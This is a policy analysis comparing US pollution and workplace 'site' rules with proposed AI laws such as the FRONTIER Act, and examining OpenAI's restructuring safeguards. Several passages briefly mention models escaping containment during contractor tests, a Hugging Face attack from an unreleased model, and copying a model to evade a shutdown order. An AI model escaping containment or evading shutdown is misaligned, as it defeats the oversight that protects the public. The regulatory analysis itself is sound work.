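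An environmental group challenged the bubble and lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984). The group's best example was an old plant that replaces a large boiler with a cleaner one that still emits more than 100 tons a year. The same boiler at a new plant would need a permit and have to meet the lowest achievable emission rate. The group saw no reason to treat the boiler differently just because it was in an old plant.

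The EPA answered that the stricter definition discouraged owners from replacing dirty equipment at all. A hypothetical plant with two boilers, which emit 600 and 400 tons a year, illustrates the disagreement. The owner wants to replace the 600-ton boiler with one that emits 250 tons, or 60 tons if it has to meet the strict limit.

| What counts as the source | What the owner does | Plant's emissions afterwards |
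|---|---|---|
| Each boiler | Replaces the boiler and meets the strict limit | 60 + 400 = 460 tons |
| Each boiler | Decides the permit costs too much and keeps the old boiler | 600 + 400 = 1,000 tons |
| The whole plant | Replaces the boiler without a permit | 250 + 400 = 650 tons |

The stricter definition produces either the least pollution or the most, depending on whether the owner goes ahead with the replacement. If many owners face this choice, it produces less pollution than the bubble only when at least 65 percent of them go ahead. With a share *p* going ahead, average emissions are 1,000 − 540*p*, which falls below 650 when *p* is above about 0.65. The right definition therefore depends more on evidence about how owners respond than on language.

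A definition that covers only individual pieces of equipment also has a loophole. Ten production lines that emit 60 tons each would all fall below the 100-ton threshold, despite emitting 600 tons together. The environmental group argued that the text of the Act required the EPA to consider both the plant and its parts, which would also have closed this loophole. The EPA's plantwide definition prevents owners from splitting a plant on paper because it combines all activities that are in the same industrial grouping, on adjacent land and under common control.

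The Court found that Congress had not decided the question and deferred to the EPA's reasonable reading. US courts gave agencies this kind of deference for forty years, until the Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), although it left the results of earlier cases standing. Legislators writing a site-based rule for AI would be wise to define the site themselves, because a regulator can no longer count on the courts to accept its definition.

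### Pollution per hour or per year

The second Supreme Court case was about how to measure an increase in emissions. Duke Energy ran 30 coal-fired units at eight plants in North and South Carolina. Between 1988 and 2000 it replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes so the units would last longer and could run more hours a day. The government sued because Duke had done the work without permits.

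Both sides accepted that no unit emitted more per hour of operation than before. Suppose a boiler emits 200 kilograms an hour and runs for 5,000 hours a year, emitting 1,000 tonnes in total. If new tubes let it run for 7,000 hours, it emits 1,400 tonnes. Its annual emissions have risen by 40 percent, although its hourly rate is unchanged.

A lower court had read the permit rules as using the hourly measure, because an older EPA programme with the same statutory definition of "modification" used it. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). It said that the rules refer to tons per year and to a unit's actual operating hours, and that the EPA may interpret the word differently in the two programmes. Running a plant for longer is not a modification by itself, but the extra hours count if a physical change made them possible. The Court sent the case back without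 deciding whether Duke had broken the law, and the company settled in 2015, fifteen years after the suit began.

### What the exemption did to plants, investment and pollution

Exemptions of this kind are common in US law. Stavins's *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* reviews research on rules that treat old and new equipment differently, mainly in the car industry and under New Source Review. The studies consistently found that such rules delay replacement and raise the cost of reducing pollution. Only some found that the rules also made pollution worse.

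*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the exemption kept plants open. It uses a new collection of state sulphur rules to separate the effect of the federal exemption from that of local law. An exempt boiler was 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year, a 60 percent drop that implies a yearly chance of 1.6 percent instead of 4 percent. If those chances stayed constant, a boiler's expected remaining life would rise from 25 years to about 62. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year.

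Earlier results were weaker. In their 2006 draft, Bushnell and Wolfram found that plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to retire than plants elsewhere, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But those plants were much less likely to retire if the surrounding areas were also strict, perhaps because nobody could build a cheap replacement nearby. They called this evidence suggestive. They also cite a study of New York State in the 1980s that found fewer modifications where the rules were strict but little effect on closures. Heutel cites a study of printing and paint factories that found no significant difference in the age of equipment between states with and without such exemptions.

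The clearest test of the effect on investment is the enforcement campaign of the late 1990s. Plants that already had scrubbers were at little risk from it, so Bushnell and Wolfram compared them with plants that had none. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) concludes that stricter enforcement reduced capital investment at the plants without scrubbers. It found no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions, which the EPA had hoped to reduce. Utilities had warned that enforcement would make their plants less efficient, but the paper's 2006 draft found no sign that fuel efficiency had suffered.

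Heutel studied emissions by modeling each owner's decisions. Every year, the owner decides whether to scrap a boiler, what kind to replace it with, whether to add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal, and how hard to run it. Replacing an exempt boiler ends its exemption permanently. Heutel fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, 87 percent of which were exempt at the start. To separate the effect of the exemption from that of age, he relied on boilers 16 to 25 years old, only some of which were exempt. He acknowledges that exemptions were not randomly assigned among these boilers and that owners may have lobbied for them.

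Heutel then used the model to simulate different laws:

| Change made in 1985 | Effect on replacement | Sulphur dioxide in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| End the exemption | About 350 more boilers scrapped in the first year | About 60 percent lower |
| Keep the exemption, tighten the standard for new boilers by 10 percent | Fewer boilers scrapped | 10 percent lower |
| Keep the exemption, loosen the standard by 10 percent | About 50 more boilers scrapped in the first year | 4 percent higher |

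In the second row, a tighter standard made the exemption more valuable, so owners held on to old boilers. Surprisingly, total pollution still fell, because the new boilers they decided not to build would have burned coal, which emits far more sulphur than oil or gas.

Heutel got the 60 percent in the first row by treating the law as a charge on pollution per unit of fuel, which matches how the EPA wrote the standards. When he treated it as a charge on total pollution, owners could comply by running old boilers less, and ending the exemption reduced emissions by only about 5 percent. The larger figure also mostly reflects how many boilers were exempt, and is weak evidence of whether the exemption changed their owners' behaviour.

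These findings are compatible. The exemption appears to have kept old plants open and running longer, while the crackdown of the 1990s changed little except investment. The size of the harm is much less certain. In the 2022 draft of their study, Bialek and colleagues estimated the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at $65 billion for 1998 alone, but the later version, by Bialek-Gregory and colleagues, put it at up to $2.5 billion a year.

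Old plants remained a large part of the industry. A table in the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) lists 56 percent of large coal-fired boilers as having no controls for nitrogen oxides or sulphur dioxide in 2004. In 1990 Congress had avoided the argument over modifications by creating a market in sulphur permits. The market eventually covered large plants of every age, so owners of old boilers also had to pay for each ton they emitted.

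### Workplaces: one inspection and many sites

US workplace safety law places its duties on the employer, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) checks compliance one establishment at a time. An establishment is a single physical location where a company does business. If an inspector finds a blocked fire exit in one shop, the citation requires the employer to clear it in that shop. The company's other shops may have the same problem, but OSHA would normally have to visit them to prove it.

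OSHA has several ways to apply what it finds at one site to a company's other sites. The maximum fine for repeating a substantially similar violation is ten times that for an ordinary serious one, and OSHA counts earlier citations at the company's other locations. Since 2010 it has also run a Severe Violator Enforcement Program, widened in 2022, for employers with the worst records. It publishes the names of these employers, reinspects the sites where it found the violations and may inspect the company's other sites for similar hazards.

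OSHA can also negotiate a company-wide settlement. In July 2024 the discount chain Dollar General agreed to pay $12 million after repeated citations for blocked exits and unsafe storage. It also promised to correct any new violations of that kind within 48 hours of hearing about them, or pay $100,000 a day, up to $500,000. With a deal like this, OSHA does not have to prove the same case in thousands of shops. But the company has to agree to it, and a federal settlement does not automatically bind the more than twenty states that run their own workplace safety programmes.

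In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied whether a penalty at one site affects others. From 2009, OSHA issued a press release when a fine reached a set amount, about $40,000 in most regions. Sites fined just above that amount were much like those fined just below it, except that OSHA publicised the violations of the first group, so Johnson compared workplaces near each. Later inspections found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of a publicised site than at those near an unpublicised one. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

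This result is about other employers nearby, so it doesn't show that a penalised company improves its own distant sites. Its head office may send new instructions to every site, or it may treat the fine as one manager's problem. Publicity might also add less in AI, because the few frontier developers already follow each other closely and all hear about an attack such as the one on Hugging Face whether or not a regulator announces it.

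### What a site could mean for an AI developer

A law that applied to AI site by site would have to define a site. The EPA counts activities as a single source if they are in the same industry, on adjacent land and under common control. Of these criteria, only common control would be easy to apply to AI. A developer can train one model in several data centres hundreds of kilometres apart and test it on rented computers in another country.

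| Possible site | What an inspector could check there | How a developer could get round a rule tied to it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Physical security, number of chips, computing records | Rent computers elsewhere or divide the training run |
| Laboratory | Staffing, internal records, who approved a release | Give the project to another office |
| Test environment | Isolation from the internet, monitoring, means of stopping a test | Build a new one or use a contractor's |

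A data centre is the AI site most like a power plant, since it is large, expensive and hard to hide. But its owner may be a cloud company that rents computers to many customers and doesn't know what their models can do. A rule for data centres is therefore better suited to preventing theft and checking declared compute than to deciding whether a model is safe.

In 2026 Meta and Google each disclosed that models had reached outside companies during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. A regulator that keeps a separate record for each developer would have one incident in Meta's file and one in Google's, and may miss that the same contractor ran both tests. An inspection of the contractor's test environments could find a weakness that affects all its customers. Workplace law offers a precedent for holding both companies responsible, because on a building site with several employers,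 OSHA can cite the one that created a hazard and also the one with general control of the site. A similar rule for AI could make both the contractor and the developer responsible for keeping a model contained, so that neither could leave the job to the other.

The bubble would work badly for AI safety. A ton of sulphur dioxide from one boiler does about as much harm as a ton from the boiler beside it, so a cut in one can make up for a rise in the other. But extra testing of one AI model doesn't make another safer. If Alder, the invented developer with a standard of 8 weeks, tested a harmless model for 14 weeks and a dangerous one for 2, its average would still be 8 weeks, even though the dangerous model's testing was 6 weeks too short.

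The comparison fails most clearly on relocation, because a developer can copy a model to another site, which a utility can't do with a coal plant. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. The developer still needs suitable computers at the other end, but it can rent those. The original stays where it was, so one model can be in two places under two sets of rules.

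This limits what a regulator can achieve by closing a site. When a utility shuts down a boiler, the boiler stops polluting, but if a regulator shut a data centre running a dangerous model, the developer could start a copy somewhere else the same afternoon. To be effective, a shutdown order would have to cover every copy of the model and every company under the developer's control.

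## The FRONTIER Act: counting affiliated companies and setting a minimum

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the US House of Representatives, counts a developer's revenue and spending together with those of its affiliates. The bill would set a federal minimum for the frameworks that developers write. It would also create a shutdown order that binds a developer's affiliates and covers modified versions of its model.

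Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, ahead of a floor vote in December. By late November the sponsors were rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a summary of a new version on 19 November, but the full text was still unpublished ten days later.

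The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The new version would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The tiers and definitions may change too, but only the July text is public.

The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. President Trump could still veto a new version, and he suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

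### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer's duties depend on how much it and its affiliates have earned and spent over the past 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
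| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

A developer moves up a tier only if it passes both figures, and it keeps the duties of the tiers below.

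SB 53 counts only the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer near the threshold might avoid it by postponing some sales until January. That would rarely work under the federal bill, which uses a 36-month total. The federal bill also has a much lower revenue threshold for large developers. A start-up that had earned $60 million and spent $3 billion over three years would have to write a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53. The federal bill's spending figure includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company's accounts classify them.

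The bill would also require reports of incidents that SB 53 leaves out. Losing control of a frontier model would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of learning of it.

### A company's own framework and a federal minimum

As in California, each large developer would have to write its own framework and follow it. But a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. For very large developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

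Suppose the invented companies Alder, Birch and Cedar are all large developers and the federal minimum is 5 weeks of testing. The auditor would hold Alder to the 8 weeks it promises, so the total would be 18 weeks, as it was when both rules applied in the first example. But Alder could, as in California, cut its promise to 5 weeks by publishing a justification, and the total would fall to 15. If Alder were a very large developer, its verifier could object that 5 weeks was too short for such a capable model.

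It is unclear whether the Under Secretary could require 5 weeks at all. The regulations must address matters such as how a developer identifies dangerous capabilities and protects model weights. That could mean setting a level of safety, or only specifying what a framework has to describe. The section on frameworks doesn't mention the federal minimum, and the fines it sets are for violating that section. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office says frameworks must conform to the minimum. A court might read the bill the same way, but one more sentence in the bill would remove the doubt.

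The verifier would accept a developer's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage has an expected loss of $2 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were more than $2 billion. The bill doesn't specify who has to benefit, so a developer might argue that its own profits justify a greater danger to the public.

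The fines are up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day breach could cost $90 million. They apply to a very large developer that doesn't hire a verifier, withholds information or fails to respond to the verifier's report, but they don't clearly apply to one that responds and leaves the weakness in place. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If they don't, the government's main power is the emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses earlier.

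Developers would choose their own verifiers. To discourage leniency, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. A verifier keeps its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects competition to reward verifiers that are competent, fast and cheap. But a verifier could also be fast and cheap by doing superficial work, so the system depends heavily on whether the Under Secretary is willing to revoke licences.

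### A laboratory with no revenue

Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model and spent $3 billion on AI over the past 36 months, but has sold nothing. An investor has earned $6 billion from other businesses over the same period and has itself spent nothing on AI.

| Investor's position | Revenue counted | AI spending counted | Laboratory's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the laboratory through a holding company | $6 billion | $3 billion | Large |
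| Owns 27 percent without control | $0 | $3 billion | Frontier developer, the lowest |

If the investor has control, the laboratory must write a framework and undergo audits, but it doesn't need a licensed verifier because the combined spending is below $10 billion. If the investor had also spent $7 billion on its own AI projects, the total would reach $10 billion and the laboratory would move to the top tier. If the investor has a 27 percent stake and no control, the laboratory doesn't have to write a framework, even if the investor's money paid for most of its work.

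King calls the double test a loophole because a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. He would put a developer in the top tier if it exceeded either threshold. That change would cover his example but not the laboratory with the minority investor, which has no revenue and has spent only $3 billion. Congress would have to make the same change to the middle tier to cover that laboratory.

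### Whether a direct parent is an affiliate

The example used a holding company because the bill's definition of an affiliate is oddly worded. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that is "through such intermediary" controlled by the other or under common control with it. SB 53, by contrast, covers direct control as well as control through one or more intermediaries.

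Read literally, the federal definition leaves out direct control. If the investor owned all of the laboratory's shares directly, the investor would not be an affiliate and its $6 billion would not count. The laboratory would then be in the lowest tier. An investor could therefore escape the rule by removing an intermediate company, although the usual method is to add companies.

This is probably a drafting mistake. The bill has others, such as citing its definitions by letter when they are numbered. A court might reject a reading that excludes the most common kind of parent company, but a developer facing fines of $1 million a day would have good reason to argue for the literal meaning. Adding "directly or" to the definition would prevent that argument.

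The bill doesn't define control either. An investor with 27 percent might also be able to appoint directors or veto the budget, and US laws differ on whether that amounts to control. Federal banking law, for example, treats anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a class of a company's voting shares as controlling it. Under that test, the investor would be an affiliate and the laboratory would be a large developer. The Under Secretary's listed powers don't include defining control, so the courts might have to define it.

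### New owners and transferred models

The bill deals with successors most thoroughly in its emergency powers. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and the successors of both, as well as anyone else who knew about the order and helped the developer defy it. That could include a cloud company that ran a copy of the model.

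The order would automatically cover versions made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. A small model distilled from the original the week before the order would not be covered automatically, but the Secretary could add it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

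The ordinary duties have no similar clause on successors. Suppose Alder is a very large developer and sells its laboratory to Elm, a new company with different owners. Elm trains its own frontier model, spends $500 million a month and earns $200 million a month.

| Months after the sale | Elm's total AI spending | Elm's total revenue | Elm's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion | Frontier developer |
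| 2 | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | Large |
| 20 | $10 billion | $4 billion | Large |
| 26 | $13 billion | $5.2 billion | Very large |

Elm could do the same work as Alder with the same staff for more than two years before it needed a verifier. A developer also gets 90 days to comply with each new tier. The Under Secretary might argue that the price Elm paid for the laboratory was AI spending, but counting it would not give Elm any revenue. If Alder's owners also controlled Elm, the affiliate rule should add Alder's figures to Elm's from the start. Elm would still write its own framework, and could promise less than Alder had.

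A company that buys a finished frontier model and only runs it may have no duties under the bill, because the bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model or started to. The seller did the training but no longer controls how anyone uses the model. Congress could close this gap by covering companies that acquire a frontier model and requiring the seller's record and framework to transfer with it.

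The bill would at least help officials notice such sales. A large developer must register, and must renew its registration when it transfers a frontier model. If it is privately held, it must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or who held such a stake in it or its predecessor during the past five years. If it is publicly traded, it must name only owners of 50 percent or more. The laboratory with the 27 percent investor would not have to register, because only large developers do, so officials would have to find out some other way whether that investor really controlled it.

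### Thresholds that can rise but not fall

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The bill requires a review every two years that takes into account inflation and better training methods. Inflation is a good reason to raise the revenue and spending thresholds, but better methods may be a reason to lower the compute threshold. If Alder's last model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and a new method needed only a third as many, its next model could be just as dangerous but, at about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, fall outside the law.

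King would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the compute threshold, and would also cover models that score high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities. The European Commission can already cover models below its compute threshold, but under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would have to pass another law to do so.

Developers also have a reason to lobby the Under Secretary, who can raise the thresholds. A company that had earned $5.5 billion could leave the top tier if the Under Secretary raised the threshold to $6 billion. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, so an administration that disliked the law could weaken it without going back to Congress.

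### The case for regulating companies

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's training compute determines whether the law applies, while most of the duties depend on the company's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation mainly on the company, but they consider a mix of model and company criteria a sensible intermediate step.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, because the safety of its models depends on continuous monitoring and on the systems around them. A drug maker rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time. But a bank that manages itself badly can quickly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole.

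Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a developer might remove knowledge of biological weapons from its most capable model but keep it in a weaker one. Reviewers could find nothing alarming in either model on its own, but if they reviewed the whole company, they might check whether the stronger model could use the weaker one. Many small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them crosses a compute threshold.

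A law that instead applied to any model with a dangerous capability would give developers a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect disputes over what counts as training compute. The FRONTIER Act includes later fine-tuning in the total, but doesn't say whether a developer must count failed training runs or the compute used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test avoids these disputes. The test ignores revenue, so it would cover the laboratory with the minority investor if that laboratory had spent $1.5 billion last year.

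The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, bases coverage on the product. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured tests. The attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. A company might also avoid coverage by selling similar models as separate systems that each earned $400 million.

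### Small developers, joint ventures and incumbents

A company-based rule can miss small developers with dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and admit they have no very good answer. If only a few smaller companies could build models that helped with biological weapons, a separate company-based rule might cover them. If many could, the government might have to restrict who may possess such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attack. The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem a little, because its incident reports and emergency orders apply to frontier developers of any size, but it doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

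Joint ventures create a different gap. If two companies each own half of a laboratory and must agree on every major decision, neither controls it alone, so the bill would probably count neither company's revenue. Congress could fix this by counting each large shareholder's revenue and AI spending in proportion to its stake. In the earlier example, 27 percent of the investor's $6 billion is $1.62 billion, which would put the laboratory in the middle tier. The rule would need a minimum stake, perhaps 10 percent, so that developers would not have to trace every small shareholder.

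The effect on competition is harder to predict. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold protects start-ups and lets regulators concentrate on the few companies at the frontier. But some costs are proportionally larger for smaller companies above the threshold. If an annual audit cost $5 million, it would take 1.5 percent of the AI budget of a developer that spent $1 billion over three years, and 0.15 percent for one that spent $10 billion. The affiliate rule can also favour start-ups over established groups. A laboratory that sells a minority stake may stay in the lowest tier, while one that a large company buys outright may move up, which would give investors a reason to buy slightly less than a controlling stake.

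### Anthropic's draft bill and the Senate proposal

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers for catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI predicts that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

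Commerce would also need a court order to stop a dangerous model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm the order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. But requiring a court order would make it harder for an administration to use safety powers against a company it disliked. Hashim believes that Anthropic wrote the draft with this danger in mind, after the executive branch had targeted the company.

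Hashim finds the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. But the draft would override state laws such as SB 53, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a different approach. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products. According to Reuters, the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations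 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) notes that the senators had not introduced a bill by mid-September.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who sets the standard | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | The developer, above a federal minimum; a licensed verifier judges the largest | The Secretary of Commerce |
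| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | The developer and evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, at the request of Commerce |
| Senate proposal | AI developers, with no reported threshold | Congress, by requiring "reasonable" steps that officials and courts would interpret | The government, subject to challenge in court |

A duty to take reasonable steps is an industry-wide standard, but what is reasonable may vary with the danger of each model. Courts can also demand more than common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few owners supplied them. So Cedar could not defend its 2 weeks of testing just by showing that its rivals did the same, and rewriting its framework would not reduce the duty. But neither Cedar nor the government would know in advance how many weeks were enough.

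## OpenAI and xAI: what happens to safety duties when a developer is restructured

OpenAI moved its business into a new type of company in October 2025, after the Attorneys General of Delaware and California obtained safety conditions. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI about three months later. Unlike OpenAI, xAI was not controlled by a charity, so no Attorney General had the same grounds to set conditions.

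A restructuring can weaken a safety duty even if nobody intends it to, and there is no evidence that either company restructured to escape one. OpenAI said it needed a more flexible structure to raise billions of dollars, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) links the SpaceX deal to the rising cost of Musk's plans for AI and space.

### OpenAI before and after the change

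OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on investors' profits. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its initial investment, so its first $1 billion could earn it at most $100 billion. Investors put in another $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary for-profit business.

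OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. She had leverage because Delaware law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. After talks with both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

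The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must also consider interests other than shareholders' returns. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company when the restructuring took effect, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held 47 percent. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it alone the power to appoint directors. If OpenAI sold shares to the public, the Foundation's percentage could shrink without weakening that power.

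### The safety conditions

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's agreement with Bonta. Jennings obtained similar commitments before she agreed not to object.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI and the affiliates it controls develop and release models. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. SB 53 lets OpenAI release any model that OpenAI's framework permits, but the committee could still block a release if OpenAI used the framework's competitor clause to lower its safeguards. The memorandum doesn't specify when the committee must step in or how much testing is enough.

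On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, so they can't justify a release on the grounds that a delay would cost shareholders $1 billion. A director could still argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or that revenue helps the mission. *Built to benefit everyone*, by OpenAI's chair (Taylor, 2025), makes a version of the second argument, that the company's success increases the value of the Foundation's stake and lets the Foundation fund more charitable work. The rule therefore limits the reasons directors can give, but may not change many of their decisions.

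The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Bonta can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense, but the notice clause gives him no veto. If he objected, he would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. The Foundation must also notify him before any material change to the safety committee's authority. Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

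The memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court and sets no fines. Neither side can end it alone. Senior company managers must be available to meet Attorney General Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. Only the Attorney General and OpenAI are parties, so a user or campaign group would struggle to enforce it.

"I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit," Jennings told Delaware Public Media in *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025). After the Hugging Face attack, her department served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026 names both the company, which tests the models, and the Foundation, which appoints the company's directors, so a court order could bind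 both. But neither of the suit's claims is for breach of the memorandum, so it is still unknown how a court would enforce the conditions.

### What critics said was lost

The clearest loss was the profit caps. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, describes a scenario based on an economist's assumptions in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that and the nonprofit most of it. Without them, Microsoft's 27 percent stake would be worth about $8.3 trillion, if later share sales had not diluted it. The Foundation would have 26 percent, plus extra shares it is due if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Removing the caps matters for safety as well as charity, because a delay could now deprive investors of much larger profits.

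Critics also doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the opposition, pointed out to Obsolete that the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, so Foundation directors who wanted to dismiss the company's board would have to dismiss themselves. The memorandum required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, notes that only two of eleven directors were then Foundation-only.

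Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted against him left. That episode supports Weissman's doubts about the board's power, though it also shows that directors once tried to use it.

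OpenAI says the shared directors prevent "fragmented governance", and Taylor calls the structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The company had told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that its opponents held "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose. Bonta replied in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritise safety. Jennings relied on the directors who sit only on the Foundation's board to judge the company's safety independently.

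Some critics accepted part of this defence. Hedley welcomed the committee's power to halt releases and the rule about considering only the mission. Todor Markov, another former employee, found the outcome better than he had expected, because Foundation directors owe a legal duty to the mission that the Attorneys General can enforce. Shared directors are also less of a problem for the committee's power, since the committee can stop a release without dismissing anyone. But the memorandum bars only the committee's chair from the company's board, so the other members may serve on both the committee and the board.

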